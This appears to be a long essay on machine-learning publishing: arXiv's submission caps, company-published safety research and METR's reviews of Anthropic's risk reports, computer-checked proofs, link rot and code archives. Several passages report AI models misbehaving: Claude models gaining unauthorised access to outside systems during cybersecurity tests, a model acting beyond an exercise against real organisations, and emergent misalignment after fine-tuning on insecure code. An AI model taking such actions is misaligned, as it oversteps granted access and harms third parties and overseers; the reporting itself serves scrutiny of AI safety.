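Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active at once. Papers that moderators reject count towards the monthly total, but new versions of existing papers do not. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limits a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI.

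arXiv's main argument is fairness. There used to be a practical limit to how many papers a person could write, and moderators restricted the few who went well beyond it. AI has removed that limit. Thomas Dietterich, who now chairs the editorial advisory council, says that a relatively small share of authors send in large numbers of poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Other people's papers can then wait for days or weeks. arXiv also complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who divide one study into several papers.

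The delay figures support only part of this. Some papers waited for weeks, but the average delay showed no sustained increase up to early July 2026. The figures leave out papers that moderators never announced, and they end before the record months of September and October. They also don't measure how hard moderators had to work to keep up. Still, the strain on volunteers is better documented than the harm to other authors.

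#### Who sets the pace

Avasthi objects that arXiv has limited the number of papers to what its volunteers have time to check. In her view, the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on "human bandwidth" instead of how much science people are doing. Researchers who use AI tools well can move from one question to the next in days, and they will reach the limit first. She would prefer arXiv to revise the assumption that a person must look at every submission.

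This is a fair description of the policy, but the loss is smaller than it sounds because the policy limits only how often one person may submit. A researcher who has sent two papers in the first week of October can ask a co-author to send the third, or wait until 1 November. Waiting does matter if a competitor posts the same idea in the meantime. Avasthi's examples of those who would be affected include a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work and a student posting the chapters of a thesis. The student may have no co-author to ask.

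The same loophole weakens arXiv's case, because a paper counts only toward its submitter's limit. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns submitting. Ten people who put all their names on every paper could still submit 20 a month. arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and Avasthi points out that this would work just as well for a paper mill, a business that produces bogus papers for sale. The January rule makes this harder, since every new submitter now needs either a record on arXiv or a willing endorser. The two rules together may do more than the limit alone.

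Avasthi argues that if a few authors cause the trouble, arXiv should restrict those authors. arXiv used to do something similar, letting each moderator decide on limits. But identifying the offenders and handling their complaints takes time that arXiv is trying to save. A uniform limit is crude, but software can apply it, and nobody can accuse a moderator of favouritism.

#### Whether servers are turning into journals

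Avasthi's more serious objection is to arXiv's request, in its answers to common questions, for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared". She replies that journals have always decided when work is ready, and that preprint servers exist so that authors can decide for themselves. A single figure with its data, a failed experiment or a small change to a method may help another laboratory months before a finished paper would. Under a limit of two, each of these small contributions uses half the allowance.

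Counting rejections toward the monthly limit adds to this. arXiv counts them because rejected papers take up moderators' time too. An author who is unsure whether a paper will get through now risks half the month's allowance by submitting it, although a paper that the author pulls before announcement doesn't count. Avasthi expects people to censor themselves. Some will hold back weak papers, as arXiv intends, but others will hold back unusual ones, because moderators are most likely to misjudge work that doesn't resemble what they normally see.

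Machine learning particularly needs small negative results. Much of the trouble with weak baselines and lucky random seeds persists because researchers rarely publish runs that fail to beat an older method. Because of its standards on significance, arXiv was never a very good place for a one-page report of such a run, but authors had little reason not to submit one.

#### Screening by machine

Avasthi wants arXiv to use better tools to handle the flood of papers. It would quickly accept papers that link their claims to data, code and a record of how the work was done, and hold others for a closer look. Software would also test whether the statistics follow from the deposited data and whether the methods support the claims. She thinks honest researchers can attach such a record with little effort, while faking one convincingly for thousands of empty papers would be much harder.

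Part of this is realistic, since ICLR has already searched every submission for invented references, with people confirming each case. Automated judgments of whether a result is sound are less reliable. In hundreds of cases at the Hugging Face event, one automated judge both accepted and rejected the same claim, depending on which logbook it was given. Files that look like experimental output are also getting easier to generate. About half the 2024 papers at the three main conferences had no public repository containing training or test code, so a fast lane for documented work would leave many honest authors in the slow lane. That might be good if it persuaded them to release their code, but theorists would need a separate route.

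#### The first month

The limit has not reduced the total so far. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October. That is 4.4 per cent more than in September, but the daily average rose by only about 1 per cent because October is a day longer.

One month is too short to judge the policy. Submissions vary with conference deadlines, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the limit. The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of success, since arXiv wants to stop a few people from using up moderators' time. Even if the policy led those people to send fewer papers, the total could rise because others sent more. The number of papers per submitter, or the hours moderators spend on rejections, would be a better test.

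### Borrowing certification from peer review

The substitution argument starts from the premise that a preprint registers and distributes a finding. This is still true for most machine-learning papers, but it now depends on conditions that the argument omits. The author needs an endorsement and room in the monthly submission allowance, and a venue must already have accepted the paper if it is a survey or position paper.

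Several of arXiv's conditions rely on peer review. arXiv asks for acceptance elsewhere before it considers a computer-science survey or lets a banned author return. If it has repeatedly declined an author's papers, it may ask the author to build up a conventional publication record before submitting more. In some cases it will consider an appeal only after a conventional journal has accepted the paper. In each case, moderators lack the time or evidence to decide, so arXiv uses a decision others have already made. If conferences and journals disappeared, arXiv would have to make these decisions itself or do without them.

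A supporter of the substitution argument could choose the second option and let everything in. Authors can already post whatever they like on their own websites, and search engines or AI assistants could sort through the results. Anyone could distribute a paper this way, but readers would have to do the moderators' work, and papers by unknown authors would be the easiest to ignore. arXiv is useful partly because moderators remove the worst submissions before the daily list goes out.

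The peer review used to certify papers is also under strain. ICLR's 2027 round had slightly more papers under review than arXiv received across all subjects in September, and ICLR's organisers have had to limit submissions per author. Requiring acceptance elsewhere shifts some work from arXiv's moderators to conference reviewers, who are already short of time.

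## Research published only by companies or on forums

Some influential AI research never appears in a journal or at a conference, and some isn't on arXiv either. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a technical report or a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the company's safety tests. Companies seldom submit these documents for peer review, but DeepSeek submitted its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes much of its research on the inner workings of language models on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, post findings on the discussion site LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for specialists.

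Companies have also begun to publish risk reports, in which they argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long. Its case about misalignment consists of eight claims, including that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. The report covers both public and unreleased models, and it includes Claude's review of the argument.

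### Why safety researchers publish this way

Conferences are too slow for research on current models. With a review schedule like that of NeurIPS, a paper submitted in August would get a decision around the turn of the year, when the models it covers might be out of date. Before a model's release, only the company's employees and outsiders it gives access to can study the model.

AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works on outside investigations of AI companies at the research organisation METR. She says this is because competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately, and adds that the public documents usually lack the detail other companies would need to copy a method.

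The web journal Distill tried to bring formal review to online research. It published interactive articles about machine learning, and its editors hoped that the status of a journal would persuade institutions to take them seriously. Reviewers posted their comments as issues in the article's GitHub repository, which Distill made public, reviews included, when it published the article. Experts could continue to review the article afterwards. Distill (2018) also encouraged "active reproducibility", in which authors include a notebook that lets readers repeat the work in their browser. A website can therefore make research easier to check than a PDF can.

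Distill stopped taking new submissions in July 2021. Distill (2021) said that being a journal had made little difference, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and conservative ones were not swayed by journal status. The volunteer editors were also burnt out. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles and found it hard to coach authors and then accept or reject their work.

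The editors now thought most papers should be self-published, with formal review concentrating on controversial and important ones. In their experience, authors get faster and more useful criticism by asking colleagues. They doubted that journals catch many errors, and pointed out that most papers have only a handful of readers, the same people journals ask to review them. Concentrating formal review on fewer papers is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers. But authors who choose their own critics may choose friendly ones, and newcomers may not know anyone to ask.

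Chris Olah, who helped draft the announcement, went on to lead the Anthropic research published on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Some papers there include comments and reproductions by outside researchers the authors invited, which is close to what the Distill editors recommended.

### What outsiders cannot repeat

If a company keeps the weights, training data and prompts private, outsiders can't rerun or reimplement its experiments. They can try the same idea on another model, but a different result may only mean that the models differ.

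Mistakes in a company's private evidence may go unnoticed unless the company looks again. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company noticed these transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident.

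Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no other cases of similar severity. Readers of the July announcement could not have discovered the missing incident, and they also have to trust the company about the new total.

Testers with their own access to a model are in a better position. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 through a cybersecurity exercise 43 times. In nine runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this in August, more than two months before Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

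### Commissioned reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with the company's cooperation. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Two other Anthropic researchers reviewed the report, and the company shared the unredacted and redacted drafts with METR for its outside review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

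Reviewers with this kind of access can find errors. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and considered the sample too small and the questions badly framed. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, and agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

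METR published two reviews of that section, one of the original and one of a revised version. METR (2026) had done the same in March for a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. This resembles a journal's round of revisions, except that the first version was already public and readers can still see the review of it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

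Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

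#### More access, but more redactions

METR then got much better access. As 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six people at outside evaluator METR employee-like access"), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people at METR could use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic could redact confidential information from their risk analysis but could not veto its publication.

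In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it did accept free use of the company's models. At 40 hours a week, the work comes to

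2.5 × 11 × 40 = 1,100 hours

Four conference reviewers who each spend three hours on a paper put in 12 hours between them.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this on a benchmark estimate of 1.9 times, and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers would need the underlying evidence to choose between these figures, but METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms.

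The same access informed METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the last row of this table.

| Date and subject | What METR worked from | METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted draft and other internal material | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| May 2026, automated research | Report and some non-public material | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
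| October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the report only | Best guess was to agree, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion all four times, but it often criticised the reasoning, so its approval does not look automatic. It is not yet known what would happen if METR judged the risk to be high and Anthropic wanted to release the model anyway.

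#### Whether METR is independent enough

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot work as a check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such connections might have to withdraw from an audit.

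Conference reviewers often know the authors in their field too, but the authors don't choose them. A conference can also reject a paper without the authors' permission, while METR can only publish its disagreement. METR's record of criticism is some evidence that its judgement is independent, but it doesn't resolve the objection about authority.

Cotra wants reviewers to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell good reviewers from lenient ones. She would ask readers to trust that METR is not lying, but not to trust its scientific judgement. She concedes that perfect openness is impossible. In its August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for instance, METR described its methods but did not release its prompts or code. By Cotra's standard, the November assessment gives outsiders a poor basis for judgement, however careful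 METR was, because most of the best evidence is missing.

### Comments and reimplementation

Forum comments are free for the company and can arrive within hours, but commenters can work only with what has been released. The commenter on the Hugging Face event could find the contradictory verdicts only because the records were public. Blog writers have also picked out awkward passages in company reports. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses training in which grading put pressure on a model's written reasoning, and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. It could discuss these only because Anthropic had disclosed them.

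When data are private, outside readers have to estimate the numbers. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord posted an analysis of how much language models gain from additional reinforcement learning. He estimated slopes from redacted charts and, after several further steps, concluded that this kind of training was near its effective limit. An error in reading the charts would affect every later step, and outsiders cannot check his estimates against the original data. The post received more attention during a themed week on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026. In April, The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, was still considering whether to evaluate it (*Team Discussion*, 2026).

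Nobody seems to have counted how many errors forum readers catch or miss. A post without critical comments may be sound, or it may not have interested anyone who knew enough to find its mistakes.

Reimplementation is a stronger check, provided that the finding doesn't depend on one company's model. In a February 2025 preprint, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a language model trained further on about 6,000 examples of insecure code began to give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Their main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose weights are private. But they released the training data and also found a weaker effect in an open model, so other teams could test the claim without OpenAI's help.

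More than a year later, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well while becoming less broadly misaligned. They found no convincing example. They also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Outsiders could not have done the same with GPT-4o because they had no way to measure its internal activity.

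Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Two teams that asked different questions could therefore report very different rates and both still confirm the original conclusion. Experiments on open models also can't show how often the effect occurs in a company's private model, which a risk report would need to establish.

### Proofs that a computer can check

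Mathematicians can avoid much of this difficulty. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, together with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Checking such a proof takes three steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, using precise definitions and a stated list of axioms, the assumptions that mathematicians accept without proof.
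2. The author, whether a person or an AI model, writes out the proof so that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved.
3. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them fails.

Anyone with the files can recheck a Lean-certified proof, however the author found it and even if the model that wrote it is private. OpenAI has released such a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict infinite speeds. Scientific American wrote that Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness". Earlier, in February 2026, when OpenAI shared its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

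People still have to check that the formal theorem means what the authors say it means, because a correct proof of a mistranslated statement proves the wrong thing. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that makes this easier by listing its twelve main results and the axioms behind each, so a reader checking the translation can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. According to the release, only AI agents have reviewed it so far.

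Certifying the proof in Lean also does not settle who deserves credit for it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge had been using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this.

A training experiment has no equivalent certificate because its result does not follow logically from the paper's text. A score of 76.4 per cent, for example, depends on what happened when a particular program ran on particular machines. Outsiders with the right files can recalculate the score, but no finite set of runs can prove that the method is better in general.

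Risk reports are even further from proof. Anthropic claims in its August report that harm from certain hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A computer could check whether such claims are logically consistent, but somebody still has to judge how likely each one is.

### A journal for alignment research

The founders of the Alignment Forum believed online discussion could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review than a journal or conference. The organisers of a new Alignment Journal agree that forums are fast and that a few papers there get close scrutiny. But they say all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review, and experts generally get no reward for providing it. Forum posts also do less for a researcher's career and carry less weight in public debate than reviewed papers.

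The organisers plan to pay reviewers, credit them for their reviews, and have them write an abstract summarising their assessment. They also want to automate parts of the process. Payment may prevent some of the exhaustion that ended Distill, whose editors were volunteers. But it won't give reviewers access to a company's private weights or transcripts, so for much company research the journal would have to negotiate the kind of access that METR has or trust the results the company reports.

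## Archives, broken links and paywalls

The substitution argument relies on archives to preserve papers and their artifacts. Archives preserve papers fairly well, but code, data and web pages are less secure because most authors only link to a copy that its owner can change or delete. Rochana Obadage and colleagues estimate that about 55 per cent of recent arXiv papers contain at least one link, compared with almost none in 1993 (in Kelly and Reyes Ayala, *Proceedings of the Web Archiving and Digital Libraries (WADL) Workshop 2025*, 2025).

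### How material disappears

GitHub held 99 per cent of the linked code in Blum and Schenkel's data. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) points out that the owner of a project on such a site can alter, rename or remove it at any time. *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers* (2019) tracked about 1,800 repositories for one month, during which several disappeared.

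Authors under double-blind review often put their code on a site that hides their names, and the link expires after the review. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) looked for the code behind 104 papers on using language models to confirm security flaws in software. Only 59 had anything publicly accessible. Two anonymous links worked when first checked but had expired by the time of the download attempt.

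Links can break when an entire hosting site closes. Google Code, once one of the most popular code-hosting sites, shut in 2016 with more than 1.5 million projects. Google kept a read-only copy, but the addresses printed in papers no longer lead to the intended material. A company can also break links to its own research pages by redesigning its website without redirecting the old addresses.

Owners of datasets may have good reasons to remove them. In 2020, researchers at MIT withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, because it contained offensive images and labels. CIFAR-10, a labelled subset, remained available, but only people with an old copy can rerun an experiment on the full collection. An archive that kept distributing the pictures would have defeated the purpose of withdrawing them.

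A link can also keep working but lead to different content, which researchers call content drift. *Cited But Not Archived* (Escamilla, Klein and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Jones and colleagues in which 75 per cent of the web pages that scholarly papers linked to had changed. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a file, so readers can usually recover the code as it was at publication, but only if the paper identifies the version. Ordinary web pages keep no such history, and their dates can mislead. Lesley Frew and colleagues studied pages that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took offline and restored in early 2025. On 957 of them, the text had changed but the "last updated" date had not. The researchers could detect this only because a web archive had saved the earlier versions.

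### How many links are broken

Four surveys measured link rot, the gradual failure of web addresses. Blum and Schenkel tried to retrieve the GitHub repositories of computer-science papers in December 2024. Escamilla and colleagues tested links to GitHub and three similar sites in papers from arXiv and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) covers links to data and methods in several fields, and *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) covers links to code and data.

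| Survey | Links | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Blum and Schenkel | GitHub repositories | 3.2% |
| Escamilla and colleagues | Four code-hosting sites | 6.0% |
| *The Rise of Open Science* | Papers from 2021 | under 5% |
| *The Rise of Open Science* | Papers from 2011 | about 15% |
| *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* | Papers from 2022 | 4.8% |
| *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* | Papers from 2017 | 29.8% |

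Older links are more likely to be broken, and failure rates also vary by host. In the software-engineering survey, 32.6 per cent of links to temporary file-sharing drives had failed, as had 11.8 per cent of those to personal home pages. Escamilla and colleagues tested links to code hosts and found that about 5 per cent of those to GitHub were dead, compared with 24 per cent of those to Bitbucket, a smaller competitor.

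Hicsonmez and colleagues got a much higher figure for machine learning. They could not download a repository from 26 per cent of the links that a language model had identified as the authors' code (10,995 of 42,181). Link rot is probably not the main reason, because the oldest papers did not have the highest failure rate. The rate was 27 per cent for papers from 2021, 22 per cent for 2023 and 30 per cent for 2025.

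Late uploads and wrongly chosen links may explain many of the failures, so the overall figure of 26 per cent is an upper limit on the share of dead links. The NeurIPS 2025 result looks especially doubtful, because the model found a supposed code link in 96 per cent of the papers and 41 per cent of those links failed. For readers who want the code, it makes little difference whether the authors deleted it or never uploaded it.

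All of these surveys depend on software to find the links, and software can miss them because PDF files break long addresses across lines and sometimes store them in a separate layer. Obadage and colleagues found 87 valid links by hand in ten arXiv papers. A simple search of the text extracted from the PDFs found only 22 of them, and combining four file formats raised this to 76. Ten papers are too few for a reliable error rate, but a survey could miss many links, and so could an archive that tries to save everything papers link to.

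### The Wayback Machine

The best-known remedy is the Wayback Machine, a public collection of old web pages run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco. It works as follows:

1. A program called a crawler visits a page, or a reader submits the address through a form called Save Page Now.
2. The archive stores what the website sends back, along with the date and time.
3. If the page later changes or disappears, readers can enter its old address and choose a date.

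Sawood Alam and Mark Graham of the Internet Archive checked the Wayback Machine for 5.4 million web addresses from a Pew Research Center study, which had found that about a quarter no longer worked. They report that the archive had copies of more than half of the dead pages, so only about one in ten of all the pages was missing altogether. Another 18 per cent were still online but not in the archive, and would be lost if their owners removed them.

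The result probably overstates the Wayback Machine's coverage somewhat. Many of the addresses came from Common Crawl, another large collection of web pages, and the Wayback Machine has recently been adding Common Crawl's pages to its own collection. Alam and Graham also didn't check whether the saved pages contained anything useful.

For code, the results are far worse. GitHub shows every file on a separate web page, so a crawler that saves a project's home page may get the description but none of the program. *GitHub Repository Complexity Leads to Diminished Web Archive Availability* (Calano, Weigle and Nelson, 2025) found that the Wayback Machine held less than 5 per cent of a repository's source files on average, and none for most repositories. It held only 15 per cent even of the files linked directly from the home page. The median repository in Blum and Schenkel's study had 39 files,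 5 per cent of which is about two.

Alam and Graham list other obstacles, including pages that require a login or payment, pages assembled by scripts in the reader's browser, and sites that block crawlers.

#### Sites that block the archive

More sites now block the Internet Archive's crawler because of AI. News publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Wayback Machine to train models without paying. In a statement reprinted in MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard*, a New York Times spokesperson objected that the Wayback Machine offers "unfettered access to Times content". Reddit blocked the crawler in 2025. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that 241 sites were blocking it, including 23 news organisations. By June, Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) was reporting that hundreds of local newspapers and broadcasters were blocking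 it.

In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, disputes the publishers' reasoning. According to Fortune, he says the archive already has controls against large-scale copying. Publishers may reasonably doubt that these controls will always work, but a publisher that keeps the only copy of an article can revise it without anyone being able to prove the change.

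Few machine-learning papers depend on local newspapers. The blocks matter more for research on AI's effects, which often cites news reports, and for work that uses Reddit posts as data or evidence. If AI companies began to block archives, that would also matter a great deal, because they publish many of their safety reports only on their own websites.

There is no web archive of similar size to use in place of the Internet Archive. When Escamilla and colleagues searched twelve archives for links to code, the Internet Archive held 59 per cent of the saved copies. Another 23 per cent were at the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt, which has mirrored the Internet Archive's collection since 2022. A site that blocks the Internet Archive is therefore likely to disappear from the mirror too.

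### Depositing the files

Authors can avoid most of these problems by giving an archive the files themselves. A common choice is Zenodo, a free repository for research files operated by CERN, the European physics laboratory. Authors who already use GitHub can connect the two services:

1. The authors link their GitHub repository to Zenodo.
2. They mark a version of the code as a release, ideally the one that produced the paper's results.
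3. Zenodo copies that version and gives it a DOI, a permanent identifier that is separate from the web address.
4. The authors cite the DOI in the paper.

A DOI works like an entry in a directory. A registration agency records the file's address, and the organisation that holds the file updates the entry if the address changes. Readers can keep using the same DOI as long as someone maintains both the entry and the file.

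*An open framework for archival, reproducible, and transparent science* (2025) compares several research archives and finds that Zenodo meets all but two of the paper's requirements. Readers can't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, to copy a repository and its full history from Zenodo. Zenodo also has no dedicated store for containers, which package a program with the software it needs. A bigger limitation is that Zenodo holds only what authors choose to deposit. Escamilla and colleagues cite a study in which 47 per cent of academics who wrote software put it in an archive of this kind. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) recommends Zenodo after finding that four of 342 links to papers' own repositories no longer worked.

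#### Software Heritage

Software Heritage, a nonprofit organisation supported by UNESCO, tries to collect all publicly available source code without waiting for authors to submit it, and had saved more than 300 million projects by 2025. *Archiving and referencing source code with Software Heritage* (2020) explains that anyone can also ask it to save a particular repository by submitting the address and repository type in a form, without needing an account. Software Heritage then copies the code and its full history of changes.

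An archive can identify code by its content. A hash function turns each file into a string of 40 letters and digits. A folder's string is calculated from the strings of everything inside it, so changing one character in one file changes the identifier of the whole folder. Anyone who has a copy can repeat the calculation and check the result against the identifier in the paper. A DOI does not provide this check, and neither kind of identifier establishes that the code produced the paper's results.

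*How to use Software Heritage for archiving and referencing your source code* (2019) gives the example of a 2012 article whose code was on Gitorious, a hosting site that has since closed. The address printed in the article no longer works, but readers can find the code in Software Heritage. Authors can cite a whole project there, one version of it or a single line of code.

Software Heritage leaves out compiled programs and other files that authors attach to a release, as well as a project's home page and discussions. This is a serious gap for machine learning. Authors often keep weights and datasets on other sites, so the archived program may lack files it needs to run. The missing discussions include GitHub issues, where users report trouble reproducing a result. *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2020) describes a proposal to archive these discussions along with the code.

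Software Heritage's coverage is also incomplete. Escamilla and colleagues found that it held 68 per cent of the repositories that papers linked to. For repositories it had not archived by the time of publication, the median delay before the first copy was 360 days. Others had a copy from before publication but none from afterwards, so the archived version may lack the authors' final changes.

Escamilla and colleagues describe about a third of the dead repositories as unrecoverable, because neither Software Heritage nor any web archive had a copy. The true loss is probably greater, because another 31 per cent were only in web archives, which, as Calano and colleagues showed, usually have little of the code. If those copies don't count, nearly two-thirds of the dead repositories are lost, unless somebody has a private copy.

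Storage is not the main obstacle. The repositories in Blum and Schenkel's study averaged 63 megabytes. If every one of the 5,290 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025 had a repository of that size, the total would be

5,290 × 63 MB ≈ 333 GB

The code for a conference's papers would fit on an ordinary hard disk. Weights and large datasets would need far more space, but the conference could easily save a copy of the code when it publishes each paper. At present, authors have to save the code themselves, and they may have moved on to the next paper.

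### The closure of Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and datasets and kept leaderboards for many tests. By November 2024, its main file contained 265,735 links between papers and repositories. A link could come from the paper itself, from a repository that named the paper, or from authors who added it by hand.

Meta, which had bought Papers with Code, closed it in July 2025, apparently without giving users proper notice. Blum and Schenkel could still open the site on 18 July, but by the time they prepared the final version of their paper, the address redirected to Hugging Face. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* dates the closure to 24 or 25 July, based on when users noticed. CodeSOTA has an interest in the story because it runs a competing service, but its account is consistent with what Blum and Schenkel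 saw.

The redirect makes the loss harder to detect because an old link leads to a list of currently popular papers instead of an error message. A survey that follows redirects, like the one by Escamilla and colleagues, would count that link as working. In a 2026 discussion on Hacker News, one user assumed from the redirect that Hugging Face had bought Papers with Code.

Another user in that discussion, jeffreysmith, said he had handled the purchase for Meta and then managed the team. He was sad to see the company abandon the site's mission and "let the original community resource rot". He recalled how inefficient research had been before Papers with Code organised the field's results.

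The old data files are still on GitHub. Researchers can use them to study past leaderboards or find a paper's code, as Blum and Schenkel did with their copy. But nobody updates the files, and programs that fetched data directly from the site no longer work.

The discussion began with *Reviving Papers with Code* (nielz_r, 2026), in which Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, announced a new version of the site. He explained that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, while he checks the results himself. At that point he had included only prominent papers whose methods he knew to be among the best. This is a sensible way to start, but it leaves out the obscure papers for which readers most need help finding code, and it depends heavily on one person.

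A user called marcindulak had built a simpler tool, a feed of new arXiv papers that link to a known code host. It uses no AI to read the papers, and he accepts that some links will lead to other people's code. Others can copy the program and run their own feed, so the service could continue without him.

The closure of Papers with Code complicates Donoho's account of the field, which gives public leaderboards a central role. The site brought many leaderboards together, and one company could shut it down. The papers and most of the code remained online, but it became harder to find out which result a new method had to beat.

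### Hosted models

Many papers now report experiments on a model that runs only on its provider's servers. When the provider retires the model, outsiders can no longer rerun the experiment, even if all the code is archived. SAI had this problem with four of the ICML 2026 papers.

In March 2023, OpenAI gave users only a few days' notice that it would shut down its original Codex models, which wrote code and featured in many papers. (Its current coding agent has the same name.) After researchers objected, OpenAI kept the models available to them through a special access programme. This helped for a while, but the researchers still depended on the company's willingness to provide access.

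Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Some offer dated versions to prevent this, and authors should report which one they used. A dated version can still give slightly different outputs depending on batch size and hardware, and the provider may eventually retire it too.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This promise is valuable because old models could be run again, but it doesn't give outsiders the right to run them, and it relies on the company's own storage rather than an independent archive.

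Authors can limit the damage from a model's withdrawal by depositing every prompt and answer along with the scoring program. Readers can then recalculate the score and look for mistakes in individual answers. Without the weights, they still can't draw new samples or test whether a different wording would have changed the result, which is a good reason to repeat at least the main experiment on an open model. Anyone may keep a copy of an open model, although the largest ones require expensive hardware to run.

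### Paywalls

A paper behind a paywall may be preserved but still inaccessible to many readers. Machine-learning researchers largely removed this obstacle themselves. In 2001, forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, then the field's leading journal, resigned in protest at its subscription charges and supported the new *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which was free to read online. Authors and reviewers did most of the work on either journal without pay, so the editors saw little reason to let a publisher restrict access to the papers.

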